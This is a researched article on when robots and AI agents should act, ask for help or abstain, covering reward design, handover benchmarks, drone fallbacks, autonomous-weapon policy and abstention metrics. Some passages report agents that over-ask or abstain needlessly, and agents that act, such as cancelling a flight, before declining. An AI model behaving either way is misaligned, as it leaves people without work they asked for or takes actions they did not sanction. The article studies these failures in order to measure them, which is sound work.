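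The agent earns 10 for completing the task and 2.5 for each intermediate goal, such as reaching the right cup. It also earns a total of 1 for useful questions, divided among the minimum number the task requires. It loses 0.05 for each question beyond that minimum and 0.01 for each step. A language model, given full information about the scene and the wanted object, determined in advance which goals and questions should be rewarded.

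The cap on the reward for questions closes the loophole in Jiang and colleagues' reward, since the agent can't earn more by asking forever. But the penalty for an extra question is only 0.06, including the step it uses up, so asking is worthwhile if it raises the chance of completing the task by just 0.6 percentage points. Under Derner's penalties, a needless question counts a fifth as much as a wrong act. At that ratio, the penalty for each extra question would be about 2.

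The table gives success rates in homes the agent hadn't seen, first with familiar kinds of ambiguity and then with new combinations that needed more questions.

| Agent | Familiar ambiguity | New ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| Small model trained to imitate 40,000 examples | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-4o with worked examples and a text description of what it has seen | 61.8% | 49.2% |
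| Small model trained with the full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o with worked examples and a text description of the whole home | 96.2% | 94.7% |

GPT-4o is an OpenAI model from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But the small model has half a billion parameters, and it beat every agent that had to explore the home for itself. It asked 2.6 times the minimum number of questions when the ambiguity was familiar and 2.5 times when it was new. One might expect this with a penalty of 0.06 per question.

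Ramrakhya and colleagues also tried simpler rewards. With a reward only for completing the task, the agent never asked and never succeeded, probably because it completed the task by chance too rarely to learn from it. When they added intermediate goals but no reward for useful questions, the agent learned to ask questions but not which ones would help. It asked 3.8 times the minimum number of questions and succeeded 34.9% of the time, less than the 37.3% expected from picking a cup at random and delivering it perfectly.

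The set-up made good questions easier to recognise than they would be in a real home. The agent could use only three question templates, the simulated user always answered yes or no, and the scoring model was given the identity of the right object. Ramrakhya and colleagues expect rewards from such a model to be less accurate when the agent can ask anything.

### Handing over to an unfamiliar expert

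Sometimes training can't include the helper. A drone company may train its software in one city and hire operators in another a year later. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. An agent masters one set of tasks and then faces unfamiliar ones, where an expert can take over its controls at any step and later hand them back. During training, the agent sees neither the expert nor the new tasks.

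Danesh and colleagues suggest rehearsing the handover to an expert, using substitutes for both the agent and the expert. They train a second, weaker agent on only a few of the original tasks, so that it struggles with the rest, much as the full agent will struggle with new ones. The full agent stands in for the expert. They then test different rules for when to hand over, such as different confidence thresholds, and choose the one that works best in the rehearsal.

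Researchers compared 23 methods in 19 environments that included grid mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. For each step under expert control, they subtracted a fraction of the average reward per step, testing fractions from 0 to 1. When the fraction was 1, leaving every step to the expert gave a net reward of about zero.

Methods chosen by rehearsal came first in 14 of the 19 environments, but no single method came first in more than three. Handing over at random, at a rate tuned in the rehearsal, often did about as well as methods that measured the agent's confidence or how unfamiliar the scene was. Random asking also beat the difficulty cut-off in Min and colleagues' experiment, so anyone proposing a new rule should compare it with random asking.

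To find out what limited the methods, Danesh and colleagues trained a policy directly on the new tasks with the real expert. It did substantially better in 10 environments. Replacing the rehearsal with a perfect test of each rule made little difference in most environments. Better rehearsals won't fix the main weakness, which is that a single confidence threshold is too simple a rule.

The rehearsal also uses some outside knowledge. To make the substitute agent weak enough, Danesh and colleagues had to know how badly the full agent does on the new tasks. They left out environments where they couldn't match that performance well.

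### Mistakes that nobody reports

Training in a simulator always shows whether the robot succeeded, but real work often doesn't. If a drone leaves a parcel on the wrong patio and the customer picks it up anyway, the company's records show a successful delivery. The drone would have learned the right patio by asking. This one-sided feedback can preserve a mistaken belief indefinitely, because a wrongly confident robot has no reason to ask.

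Robots can detect some of their own mistakes. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) distinguishes systems that learn the right answer only when they abstain from those that learn it only when they act. A robot arm that drops a cup belongs to the second group, since it had to try its grip to learn that the grip was bad.

Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) worked out the theory for the first kind in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*. The system starts with a list of candidate rules for when to abstain and what to do otherwise. If the rules still on the list agree on a case, it follows them. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability p and otherwise takes one of the recommended actions. When it abstains, it sees the right answer and discards every rule that would have acted wrongly.

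The random abstentions make bad rules easier to detect. If p is 5%, a rule that has been wrong in 60 such cases has less than a 5% chance of still being undetected. Raising p exposes bad rules sooner but leads to more needless questions. Over T cases, there are about pT more abstentions than under the best rule on the list that never makes a mistake, while the limit on mistakes is proportional to 1/p.

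Gangrade and colleagues proved that no method can escape this trade-off. The number of mistakes multiplied by the number of extra abstentions must grow at least in proportion to T. With T = 10,000 deliveries, ignoring constants, a drone could make about 100 mistakes and 100 extra abstentions, or about 10 mistakes and 1,000 extra abstentions. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025) instead sets a limit on the error rate and minimizes the number of questions within that limit.

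The constants are large, however. With ten candidate rules and 10,000 deliveries, choosing p to balance the two totals gives a limit of about 2,400 mistakes at 95% confidence, or nearly one in every four deliveries. The theorem shows how the totals grow, but its limit is too loose to be a useful guarantee for customers. The method did much better in practice on photographs and gas-sensor readings, where a variant with 600 candidate rules came close to the best results possible with hindsight.

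Saketos and colleagues use cautious estimates of accuracy instead of random questions. Their system learns how often a language model is right at each level of confidence, but it uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the answers so far. Suppose a drone should ask an operator unless its picks are at least 80% accurate, and the first five picks the operator checks are all right. An ordinary average would put accuracy at 100%, and the drone would stop asking, even if its true accuracy were 60%. With a planned total of 10,000 cases, their formula gives an estimate of only 10%, and the drone would need 52 right answers in a row to pass 80%.

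The drawback of pessimism is that the drone may ask too often. If the picks are really 90% accurate, it will need about 310 checked answers before the estimate passes 80%, and most of those questions will have been unnecessary.

A question is more useful if the robot can use the answer again. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a simulated household robot a memory that lasts for days, so an answer about someone's routine on Monday can prevent a wrong guess on Thursday. It also blocked questions beyond a fixed number, a stricter limit than a small penalty. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the robot asks people for demonstrations and needs fewer as its skill improves. Compared with a method that asks when the robot is uncertain, this gave a 40% improvement in the burden of human take-overs and the speed of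 learning.

### What each method needs to know beforehand

Most of these methods treat a request for help as handing the decision to a person, but sometimes neither the robot nor the person knows enough to decide alone. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four possible answers, in which the machine has one clue and the expert has another. Each can be right only half the time, as can any system that chooses between them, but a model that combines the clues is always right. With a delivery drone, the customer might know that the parcel goes beside the grill, while only the drone's camera shows where the grill is. Learning to combine such clues requires past cases that include what the person said.

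| Method | Price of help | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Adjusted to fit a budget | Many recordings of help at random moments |
| Jiang and colleagues | No fee, but bonuses and penalties for the outcome | Recordings of people's help and the progress that followed |
| Ramrakhya and colleagues | 0.05 per question over the minimum | A simulator that knows the right object and answers correctly |
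| Danesh and colleagues | A fixed fee per step, chosen by the user | The agent's average performance on the new tasks |
| Gangrade and colleagues | None, since p sets the balance | A list of candidate rules and a helper who is always right |
| Saketos and colleagues | Known costs for errors, reviews and waiting | A helper who is always right |
| Pugnana and colleagues | A budget | Past cases that include the expert's input |

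All of these methods still need the operator to supply a penalty, a budget or a reward. They differ more in what they assume about the helper. Jiang and colleagues' policy can learn that a person's help achieves little in some situations. Gangrade and colleagues' method would discard a good rule after one wrong answer from a tired operator.

A new delivery company would have no recordings of its operators to learn from, so it could begin by having its drones ask them about a random 2% of deliveries, whether or not the drones were uncertain. At 400 deliveries a day, that is eight questions a day and 400 answers after 50 days, as many examples as Ren and colleagues used to calibrate KnowNo. The answers would reveal mistakes that no customer had reported and begin to show how much the operators' help is worth. However, the operators would have to answer many questions about deliveries that would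 have gone well without their help.

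## What changes when time, power or communication is short?

A robot can't always decline to act, and its fallback options depend on its body. A robot arm can usually hold still indefinitely, but a hovering drone can do so only until its battery runs low. A fixed-wing drone can't hold still in the air, so the closest it can come is flying in circles. A legged robot uses its motors to stay upright and may fall if it loses power, so it should sit down while it still has some charge.

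### Checking that the fallback still works

Suppose the drone over the two patios arrives with 40% of its battery left, and hovering uses 4% a minute. Flying home takes 24%, including a safe reserve. Finding a clear spot nearby and landing there takes 8%.

| Minutes of hovering | Battery left | Fly home (24%) | Land nearby (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Possible | Possible |
| 4 | 24% | Last chance | Possible |
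| 6 | 16% | Too late | Possible |
| 8 | 8% | Too late | Last chance |

After the fourth minute, the drone can no longer get home safely. So each time before waiting longer, the policy has to check that there will still be an acceptable fallback afterwards. Ground vehicles need the same check, because some robotaxis have run out of charge in the street.

The latest safe time to head home can change. If a headwind of a third of the drone's airspeed picks up, the flight home takes one and a half times as long. If that flight uses 20% of the battery in calm air and the reserve is 4%, the drone now needs 34% instead of 24%, and it has to leave within a minute and a half.

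With this deadline, asking the operator is better than flying straight home only if the chance of a timely reply is above 62.5%. This assumes the earlier penalties of 100 for an error, 30 for flying home, 1 for interrupting the operator and 0.1 for each second of delay, with an operator who is wrong 2% of the time. The drone asks, and leaves for home at minute 4 if nobody has replied. If timely replies take two minutes on average, the expected penalty is 1 + 2 + 12 = 15 when a reply comes in time and 1 + 24 + 30 = 55 when it doesn't, compared with 30 for flying straight home.

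Without the limit, the drone might still be hovering when the operator replies at minute 6. If the operator says both patios are unsafe, the drone has to land on unprepared ground.

One fault can also disable several fallbacks at once. Asking for help requires a radio link, flying home requires a position fix, and landing nearby requires a camera that can see the ground. A jammer that blocks the radio may also block satellite navigation. If it does, a drone whose only plan for a lost link is to fly home by satellite navigation has no working fallback.

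### Deadlines and the time spent thinking

Checking for uncertainty takes time. Izzo and colleagues' familiarity check took up to 1.6 seconds. In *Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), a drone's call to a remote language model took about 5 seconds on average.

Suppose a drone is flying at 10 metres per second when its camera picks up a possible wire 30 metres ahead. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, which leaves 20 metres, or 2 seconds, to decide. That is just enough time for the 1.6-second check, but not for the remote call. If the drone first slows to 5 metres per second, it has 5 seconds in total before it must brake, which is about enough for an average reply but not a slow one. If it stops straight away, it can take as long to decide as its battery allows.

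The time a robot has to work out a response is the time until harm minus the time its fallback takes. If it starts only when something goes wrong, it may have no time left. Izzo and colleagues' check can take slightly longer than the time between Lou and colleagues' warning and a failure. These are different robots, but when time is that short, the arm should stop first and work out the problem afterwards.

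Extra samples are worth waiting for only if they prevent enough errors to justify the delay. In *See&Say*, using five frames instead of one raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 100 units and each second of delay as a loss of 0.1. If the accuracy gain is real, it saves 1.7 units on average, which would justify up to 17 seconds of delay. But a dog can walk onto the pad after the first frame, so the older frames can become outdated while the drone collects the newer ones.

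Moving the camera would be a better use of the time than drawing more answers from a single frame. Eight answers can show how much the model varies, but they all rely on the same image, so they can't reveal a dog hidden behind a fence. More reasoning doesn't always help either. GPT-5.4 Mini missed more faulty instructions when it reasoned at length.

### What waiting, computing and transmitting use

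When a drone hovers while deciding whether to act, hovering uses most of the energy. Suppose it takes 1,000 watts to hover, 20 watts to run the onboard computer and 5 watts to transmit. Thinking for 1.6 seconds uses 32 joules for computing and 1,600 joules for hovering. If the drone instead transmits a picture for one second and gets an answer 5 seconds after it starts sending, it uses 5 joules for the radio and 5,000 joules for hovering. A designer can therefore save energy by making the decision faster, even if the computer or radio briefly draws more power.

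A powerful computer that runs all the time, however, shortens the flight by about 9% if it draws an extra 100 watts, not counting the effect of its weight. The drone loses this flight time on every delivery, including those with only one patio.

A wheeled robot that needs only 10 watts to stand still can save energy by asking for a remote answer and waiting, if the task isn't urgent. Waiting 5 seconds uses 50 joules, while running a 100-watt computer for 1.6 seconds uses 160.

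*Distributed CNN Inference on Resource-Constrained UAVs for Surveillance Systems* (Jouhari, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2021) describes why moving a drone's computation to the ground is unreliable. Bad weather weakens the link, tall buildings and altitude interfere with it, and a constant stream of high-resolution pictures, most of them showing nothing of interest, can overload it. But the small image-recognition networks that fitted on a drone were not accurate enough. The paper proposes splitting a larger network among neighbouring drones, each of which runs some of its layers. This avoids the link to the ground but makes every drone depend on its links to the others.

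Onboard computers have improved since 2021, but the models have also grown. The largest network that Jouhari and colleagues listed had 138 million parameters. Ramrakhya and colleagues' question-asking agent, which counts as small today, has half a billion.

### Deciding when a stuck drone should call for help

One compromise is to run a small check on the drone itself and call a large model only when the check shows that the drone needs it. Park and colleagues built such a system for drones that fly into dead ends or stop making progress.

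The local software keeps flying the drone throughout. The remote model can only choose from a fixed list of recoveries, such as resuming the route, trying a local repair, holding position or aborting. The local software checks the choice before carrying it out, and falls back on its own behaviour if the reply is unsafe, unreadable or late. If no reply arrives, the drone stays stuck but under control.

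The small check is a gate that determines when the drone calls. It calculates a weighted sum of 18 numbers, including the time since the drone last made progress, the distance to the goal, the battery level and the number of calls left, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The drone calls if the score reaches 0.997, or if a separate hand-written check finds that it is blocked and making no progress. The drone can't call if it has no calls left, has called too recently or is already near the goal.

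Park and colleagues trained the gate on 651 recorded states. For each, they compared the drone's progress over the next five steps with and without a call, after subtracting penalties for the delay, the length of the exchange and any safety or planning problems. The call was worthwhile in 283 states and not in the other 368. They left out another 404 states where the comparison was unclear.

The drone flew 400 simulated missions, 40 easy and 40 hard under each of five policies. The hand-written rule makes a call in the background after 5 seconds without progress, while the drone keeps trying. After 10 seconds, the drone waits for the answer, and if it still can't call after 15 seconds, it holds its position. The rule also responds when the drone's own repairs repeatedly fail.

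| Policy | Easy missions completed | Calls per easy mission | Hard missions completed | Calls per hard mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never call | 35 of 40 | 0 | 2 of 40 | 0 |
| Call once | 39 of 40 | 1.0 | 30 of 40 | 1.0 |
| Call at regular intervals | 34 of 40 | 3.0 | 25 of 40 | 3.0 |
| Hand-written rule | 37 of 40 | 1.2 | 39 of 40 | 1.2 |
| Learned gate | 40 of 40 | 0.15 | 38 of 40 | 1.0 |

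On the hard missions, the gate led to 40 calls and 36 more successes than never calling. That is 1.1 calls per extra success, compared with 2.7 questions per extra correct plan for KnowNo. The comparison is slightly biased toward the gate, because a drone that almost always fails alone has more to gain from each call.

The timing of the calls mattered more than their number. Drones that called three times at regular intervals did worse than drones that called once. When Park and colleagues removed the hand-written check and used only the learned score, the drones made almost as many calls as before but completed 25 hard missions instead of 38. With only the hand-written check, they completed 16.

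The learned gate was no better than the hand-written rule at rescuing stuck drones. The rule completed one more hard mission than the gate but made eight more calls. When Park and colleagues limited the rule to about one call per mission, it completed 37. The gate's advantage was on the easy missions, where it made 6 calls and the rule made 48. An operator with a cheap, reliable link could reasonably use the rule, which is also easier to inspect.

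The scoring may exaggerate the gate's lead on the easy missions. About 5% of the calls failed (23 of 462), and a mission counted as a failure if any of its calls failed, even if the drone then reached its goal. For the three other policies that made calls, the number of failed calls on the easy missions equals the number of easy missions they failed. They may have flown just as well as the gate and scored lower only because they called more often.

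The gate's decisions also depend almost entirely on small differences near the top of the score's scale. In a check on 30 hard missions, the score would have triggered a call in 23 with a cut-off of 0.995, in 18 with 0.997 and in none with 0.998. A slight change in the sensor readings could change the number of calls in a similar way. A calibrated score should have a cut-off somewhere near 0.5, because the labels already account for the downside of a call.

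More complicated gates did worse than the weighted sum. A small neural network and a set of decision trees both ranked the validation states perfectly, but on other held-out states they scored 0.70 and 0.30, compared with 0.96 for the weighted sum and 0.50 for guessing. With only 651 examples, a team would be wise to start with a gate as simple as the weighted sum.

Park and colleagues also flew a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, around a blocked route. It got within a metre of the goal in all ten trials with the gate, making one call each time, and in none of the ten without it. Its average final distance from the goal was 0.19 metres with the gate and 1.16 metres without it, so on average the unaided drone missed the one-metre limit narrowly. The system ran on a laptop, so the flights show little about what a drone can compute on board.

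The study measured calls and the length of the exchanges but not energy. It used a fixed penalty for delay when labelling the states, so a 5-second wait counted the same on a full battery as on an almost empty one. Its remote model answered about 95% of the time, but a drone that loses its link for several minutes cannot make calls and has to follow a plan that someone made before take-off.

### Civil drones that lose their link

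The EU's Delegated Regulation 2019/945 sets product standards for civil drones. Drones in classes C1 to C3, which include many ordinary camera drones, must have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on other people in the air and on the ground. They must also warn the pilot of a low battery early enough to land safely. As in the battery example, the timing of the warning therefore depends on the power needed for the fallback rather than on a fixed percentage of charge.

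In the US, Part 107 of the FAA's regulations covers small drones that fly within the pilot's sight. Before take-off, the pilot must check that the control links work and that the drone has enough power for the flight. The pilot must also make sure the drone will pose no undue hazard to people, aircraft or property if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. Part 107 doesn't specify whether a drone that has lost contact with its pilot should hover, land or fly home.

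Leaving this to the pilot is easier to defend when the pilot can see the drone. The FAA has proposed separate rules, called Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, says these would let qualified operators fly routinely without a waiver for each case. On 3 December, four days before the legal deadline, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under federal review. Until the rules take effect, the conditions of each operator's approval largely determine what such a drone must do after losing its link.

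The proposal would also require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to yield to a drone in some circumstances. This matters when a drone is flying home without a link, because its operator can't steer it out of the way. Ryan adds that a report by the US Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

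A predictable fallback will sometimes be wrong. A drone that always flies home when its link fails will do so even when it faces a headwind and there is an empty field below it. Software that compared the options each time might correctly choose the field, but other pilots couldn't anticipate that choice, and engineers couldn't test every version of it in advance. A sensible compromise is to fix the order of the fallbacks before the flight (home, then a listed landing site, then the clearest ground in view) and let the drone check only which of them it can still reach.

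### Armed drones under jamming

If a weapon gives up whenever its link fails, an enemy could defeat it with a jammer, so some armed drones carry on. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Human operators chose the final targets, but the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the pilot's signal. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without any link.

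Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous weapons. An attack must stay within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't complete the attack within those limits, it must end it or "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

Under the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, a weapon that could not complete an engagement within the intended time had to end it or "seek" input from an operator. Read literally, this required only that the weapon send a request, even if jamming blocked it. Since 2023, the weapon has had to obtain an answer, so if none can get through, it must end the engagement. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, points out that the revision also added a limit on area to the existing limit on time.

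But jamming alone doesn't trigger this rule. Although the directive lists jamming and poor communications among the possible causes of failure, the weapon has to break off or request operator input only if it can't complete the engagement as intended. If an operator selected a particular tank before the link failed, and the weapon can still reach that tank within the set time and area, it may continue, and a commander who expects jamming can plan for this.

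The rule has also softened. Scharre notes that in 2012 testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, while in 2023 they had to "provide sufficient confidence" of it. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, officials must verify before formal development that the design includes the rule. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises this waiver, which does not cover the rule itself.

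The directive gives much less guidance on what a weapon should do when its identification of a target is uncertain. It separates semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, from autonomous ones, which can select their own. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but all tanks of one model do not. A semi-autonomous drone that loses the link to its operator therefore can't switch to whatever tank it finds.

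Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, even inside the original search area. The operator could decide this over a working link, but if the link is jammed, the drones would have to determine whether these are still the targets the operator selected. The more the drones search and choose targets themselves, the more they resemble autonomous weapons.

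The directive also doesn't set a level of confidence below which a weapon must hold fire. Attacking a target the commander didn't intend to attack counts as an "unintended engagement", and designers must reduce the chance of this to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". According to the text, this does not mean never engaging targets. In the terms of Chow's rule, the directive allows for penalties for both errors and abstaining, but leaves the size of each, and so the threshold, to the people who design, approve and use each weapon.

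The wording may change. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the White House had given the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and urged it to define a specific target group more tightly. No revised text seems to be public yet.

A tighter definition would still not settle what an armed drone should do after it breaks off an engagement. It may be short of battery, out of contact and carrying explosives. Flying home puts its own side at risk, while landing in a field leaves explosives where anyone could find them. The directive requires the weapon to end the engagement, but what it does next depends on that weapon's design and safety rules.

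## How should a robot's abstentions be scored?

Scoring a robot's abstentions means testing whether it declines at the right times. The usual score is the success rate, the share of tasks the robot completes correctly, but on its own this score can make a reckless robot look good.

Suppose two robots each receive 100 commands, 80 clear and 20 ambiguous. Robot A acts on all of them. It gets 2 of the clear ones wrong and guesses wrong on 8 of the ambiguous ones. Robot B declines all 20 ambiguous commands and 10 of the clear ones, asking a question each time. It acts on the other 70 and makes the same 2 mistakes as Robot A.

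| | Robot acts | Robot declines |
|---|---|---|
| It should act (80 clear commands) | Rightly acts: A 80, B 70 | Needless abstention: A 0, B 10 |
| It should decline (20 ambiguous commands) | Missed abstention: A 20, B 0 | Warranted abstention: A 0, B 20 |

Robot A's success rate is 90%, and robot B's is 68% if nobody answers its questions. Robot A scores higher even though it never abstained when it should have. Twelve of its 20 guesses were right by luck, and the success rate counts them as much as if it had asked.

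Scoring only the bottom row has the opposite problem, because a robot that never moved would get 100%, the same score as Robot B. It would also get 100% on RoboAbstention.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores software agents on both rows at once. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the original task and declines the changed one, so always acting and always declining both score 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

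Liu and colleagues check what an agent did as well as what it wrote, because some agents decline too late, for example by canceling a flight and only then noticing that the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Tests of robots need a similar check on movement, such as Jang and colleagues' 5 cm limit, because an arm that empties a cup and then asks whether it was the right one has not abstained.

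*Introspective Planning* (2024), a study of language-model planners for robots, reports two kinds of mistake separately. The overask rate is how often the planner is unsure about a clear task, and the overstep rate is how often a planner that seems certain is overconfident or wrong.

Even these two rates don't show whether the robot declined in the right way. *Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (2026) tested a language model on 32 requests, 24 of which it should not have carried out as given. With an ordinary prompt, it went ahead with 41.7% of those 24. With a rule based only on its confidence, it went ahead with none, but it abstained even when it should have asked for clarification or support. A drone that flew home from the two patios without asking would make the same mistake, and its abstention would still count as warranted in the table.

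### The risk-coverage curve

Robots A and B could be the same machine with different confidence cut-offs. With no cut-off, it has 100% coverage and a selective risk of 10%. With robot B's cut-off, it has 70% coverage and a selective risk of 2 in 70, or 2.9%. These are two points on the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) showed that AURC gives too much weight to confident mistakes. Software that makes more mistakes and is worse at detecting them can even get a better score. As an example, the table compares two drones' software on ten picks each, ranked from most to least confident.

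| Software | Wrong picks | How often a right pick outranks a wrong one | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st and 10th | 50% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Y | 4th, 5th and 6th | 43% | 0.26 | 0.18 |

Y is worse than X in both respects but has the better AURC, because X's most confident pick is wrong. If the drone acts only on that pick, its selective risk is 100%. If it acts on the top two, the risk is 50%, and so on. That mistake adds 0.29 to X's AURC, while the mistake on its least confident pick adds only 0.01.

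Traub and colleagues propose a different area, AUGRC. At each cut-off, it divides the number of wrong acts by the total number of cases, including those the system declined. BOKBO's calibration rule limits the same quantity. Under AUGRC, X's most confident mistake counts ten times as much as its least confident one, instead of 29 times, and X gets the better score.

When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence measures on six sets of real images, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the sets. On one set, a method that was less accurate and worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones scored better under AURC, mainly because its rival had made a few very confident mistakes. The images in question were ambiguous or mislabelled. Robot tests are likely to have similar problems, since people can disagree about whether a robot should have acted.

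Later work shows that AUGRC has limits too. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that when two confidence measures come from the same model, and so have the same accuracy, AUGRC depends only on how often right answers outrank wrong ones. In that case it adds nothing to AUROC, the standard measure of this ranking. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) notes that a method can have a good area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet be the worse choice at 80%. Published areas can also be hard to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) reports calculating AURC in two ways to try to reproduce an earlier result, because the original paper did not state the range of coverage.

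The area under the curve is useful for comparing methods during development, as Traub and colleagues recommend. But it averages over cut-offs that no operator would choose, such as one at which a drone makes only 5% of its deliveries. For a robot about to enter service, the results at its actual cut-off matter more.

### The price hidden in a score

A single score also assigns a value to abstaining, even if nobody chose that value. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) derives the value for several common scores. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as an error, the error rate counts it as a correct answer, and accuracy minus error rate counts it as halfway between an error and a correct answer. The table applies these scores to robots A and B.

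| Score | Price of an abstention if an error costs 10 | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 90% | 68% |
| Accuracy minus error rate | 5 | 80% | 66% |
| Error rate (lower is better) | 0 | 10% | 2% |

The hidden penalty for asking a question can also change as a robot improves. He and colleagues score their household robot by dividing its accuracy by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. Under this formula, an extra question raises the score only if it adds more successes than the current score. Robot A scores 0.9, so each question must add more than 0.9 of a success, which makes the penalty for a question almost as large as the penalty for an error. At a score of 0.5, it would be only about half as large. It is hard to see why an operator's time should count for more when the robot is more accurate.

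### Expected cost and the power-line benchmark

Expected-cost scoring makes the price explicit. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, use it for models that inspect drone photographs of power-line equipment. A model can call an item normal or defective, or answer "cannot judge", which sends the item to a person. The average cost per item is

R = π_D(ρβ + κγ_D) + π_N(α + κγ_N).

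Here π_D and π_N are the shares of items that are defective and normal. β is the share of defective items that the model classifies as normal, and α is the share of normal items that it classifies as defective. γ_D and γ_N are the shares of defective and normal items on which it abstains. The penalty is 1 for a false alarm, ρ for a missed defect, and κ for an abstention.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if κ is 0, a model can lower its apparent risk without limit by abstaining. A model that always answered "cannot judge" would receive no penalty, and people would have to do all the inspections.

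The test set contained 1,255 normal and 766 defective items. The table shows four models without special training and one after fine-tuning. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of normal items and the share of defective items that a model labels correctly, so an abstention counts as an error.

| Model | Defects missed | False alarms | Defective items unjudged | Normal items unjudged | Balanced accuracy |
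|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.0% | 70.1% | 20.1% | 25.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.9% | 31.8% | 20.9% | 22.8% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 63.3% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.8% | 2.1% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.1% |

InternVL3.5-2B, the smaller InternVL model, never called a defective item normal, but it abstained on a fifth of the defective items and raised false alarms on most of the normal ones. If abstentions carry no penalty, its total penalty is lower than InternVL3.5-8B's once a missed defect is penalized more than 1.8 times as heavily as a false alarm. If an abstention is penalized as heavily as a false alarm, that threshold rises to 2.7 times.

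These figures depend heavily on how common defects are. In the test, 38% of items were defective, but Zhang and colleagues say real defect rates are 10 to 100 times lower. If 1% of items are defective and abstentions carry no penalty, the smaller model is better only when the penalty for a missed defect is more than about 109 times the penalty for a false alarm. If an abstention is penalized as much as a false alarm, that threshold rises to about 148 times.

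At that rate, 1,000 items would contain ten defects, and neither model would help an inspection team much. The smaller model would miss no defects, but people would have to check about 960 items that it had flagged or declined to judge. The larger model would send people about 21 items but miss six of the defects.

Fine-tuning made the models far more accurate, but they stopped abstaining entirely because no training example had "cannot judge" as its answer. No test item had that answer either, so the benchmark measures how often models abstain but not whether they abstain on unreadable photographs.

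The benchmark also shows how easily comparisons can mislead. In an early comparison on different test files, vision-language models scored 13 to 15 points higher than image-only models. When Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds on the same items, the best of each scored within 0.03 points of each other. In a harder test with seven categories, two rare categories with nine items between them could move the average by 22.9 points in opposite directions. Averages can be just as unstable in a robot test with few dangerous commands.

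### Comparing the two robots

If an error costs 10, robot A's 10 errors cost 100. Robot B's 2 errors cost 20, and it also pays for 30 abstentions. If each costs c, robot B is better when

20 + 30c < 100,

which means that c must be less than about 2.67. Robot B's abstentions prevent 8 errors, so each saves an average of 8/30 of an error, or 2.67. This is Chow's rule applied to the average declined command.

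But the test included many ambiguous commands by design. The table shows how the result would change if they were rarer and each robot handled clear and ambiguous commands as it did in the test. The last column uses the penalties from the earlier drone example, in which the penalty for a question is 1% of the penalty for an error, plus another 0.1% for each second of waiting.

| Ambiguous commands | Errors prevented per 100 commands | Abstentions per 100 commands | Highest price at which robot B is better | Longest average wait |
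|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 30 | 2.67 | 257 seconds |
| 5% | 2 | 17 | 1.19 | 109 seconds |
| 1% | 0.4 | 13 | 0.30 | 20 seconds |

Most of robot B's questions are useful in the test, but more than nine in ten would be needless if only 1% of real commands were ambiguous. Testers who don't estimate how often real commands are ambiguous can therefore choose the wrong robot, even if they measure everything else perfectly.

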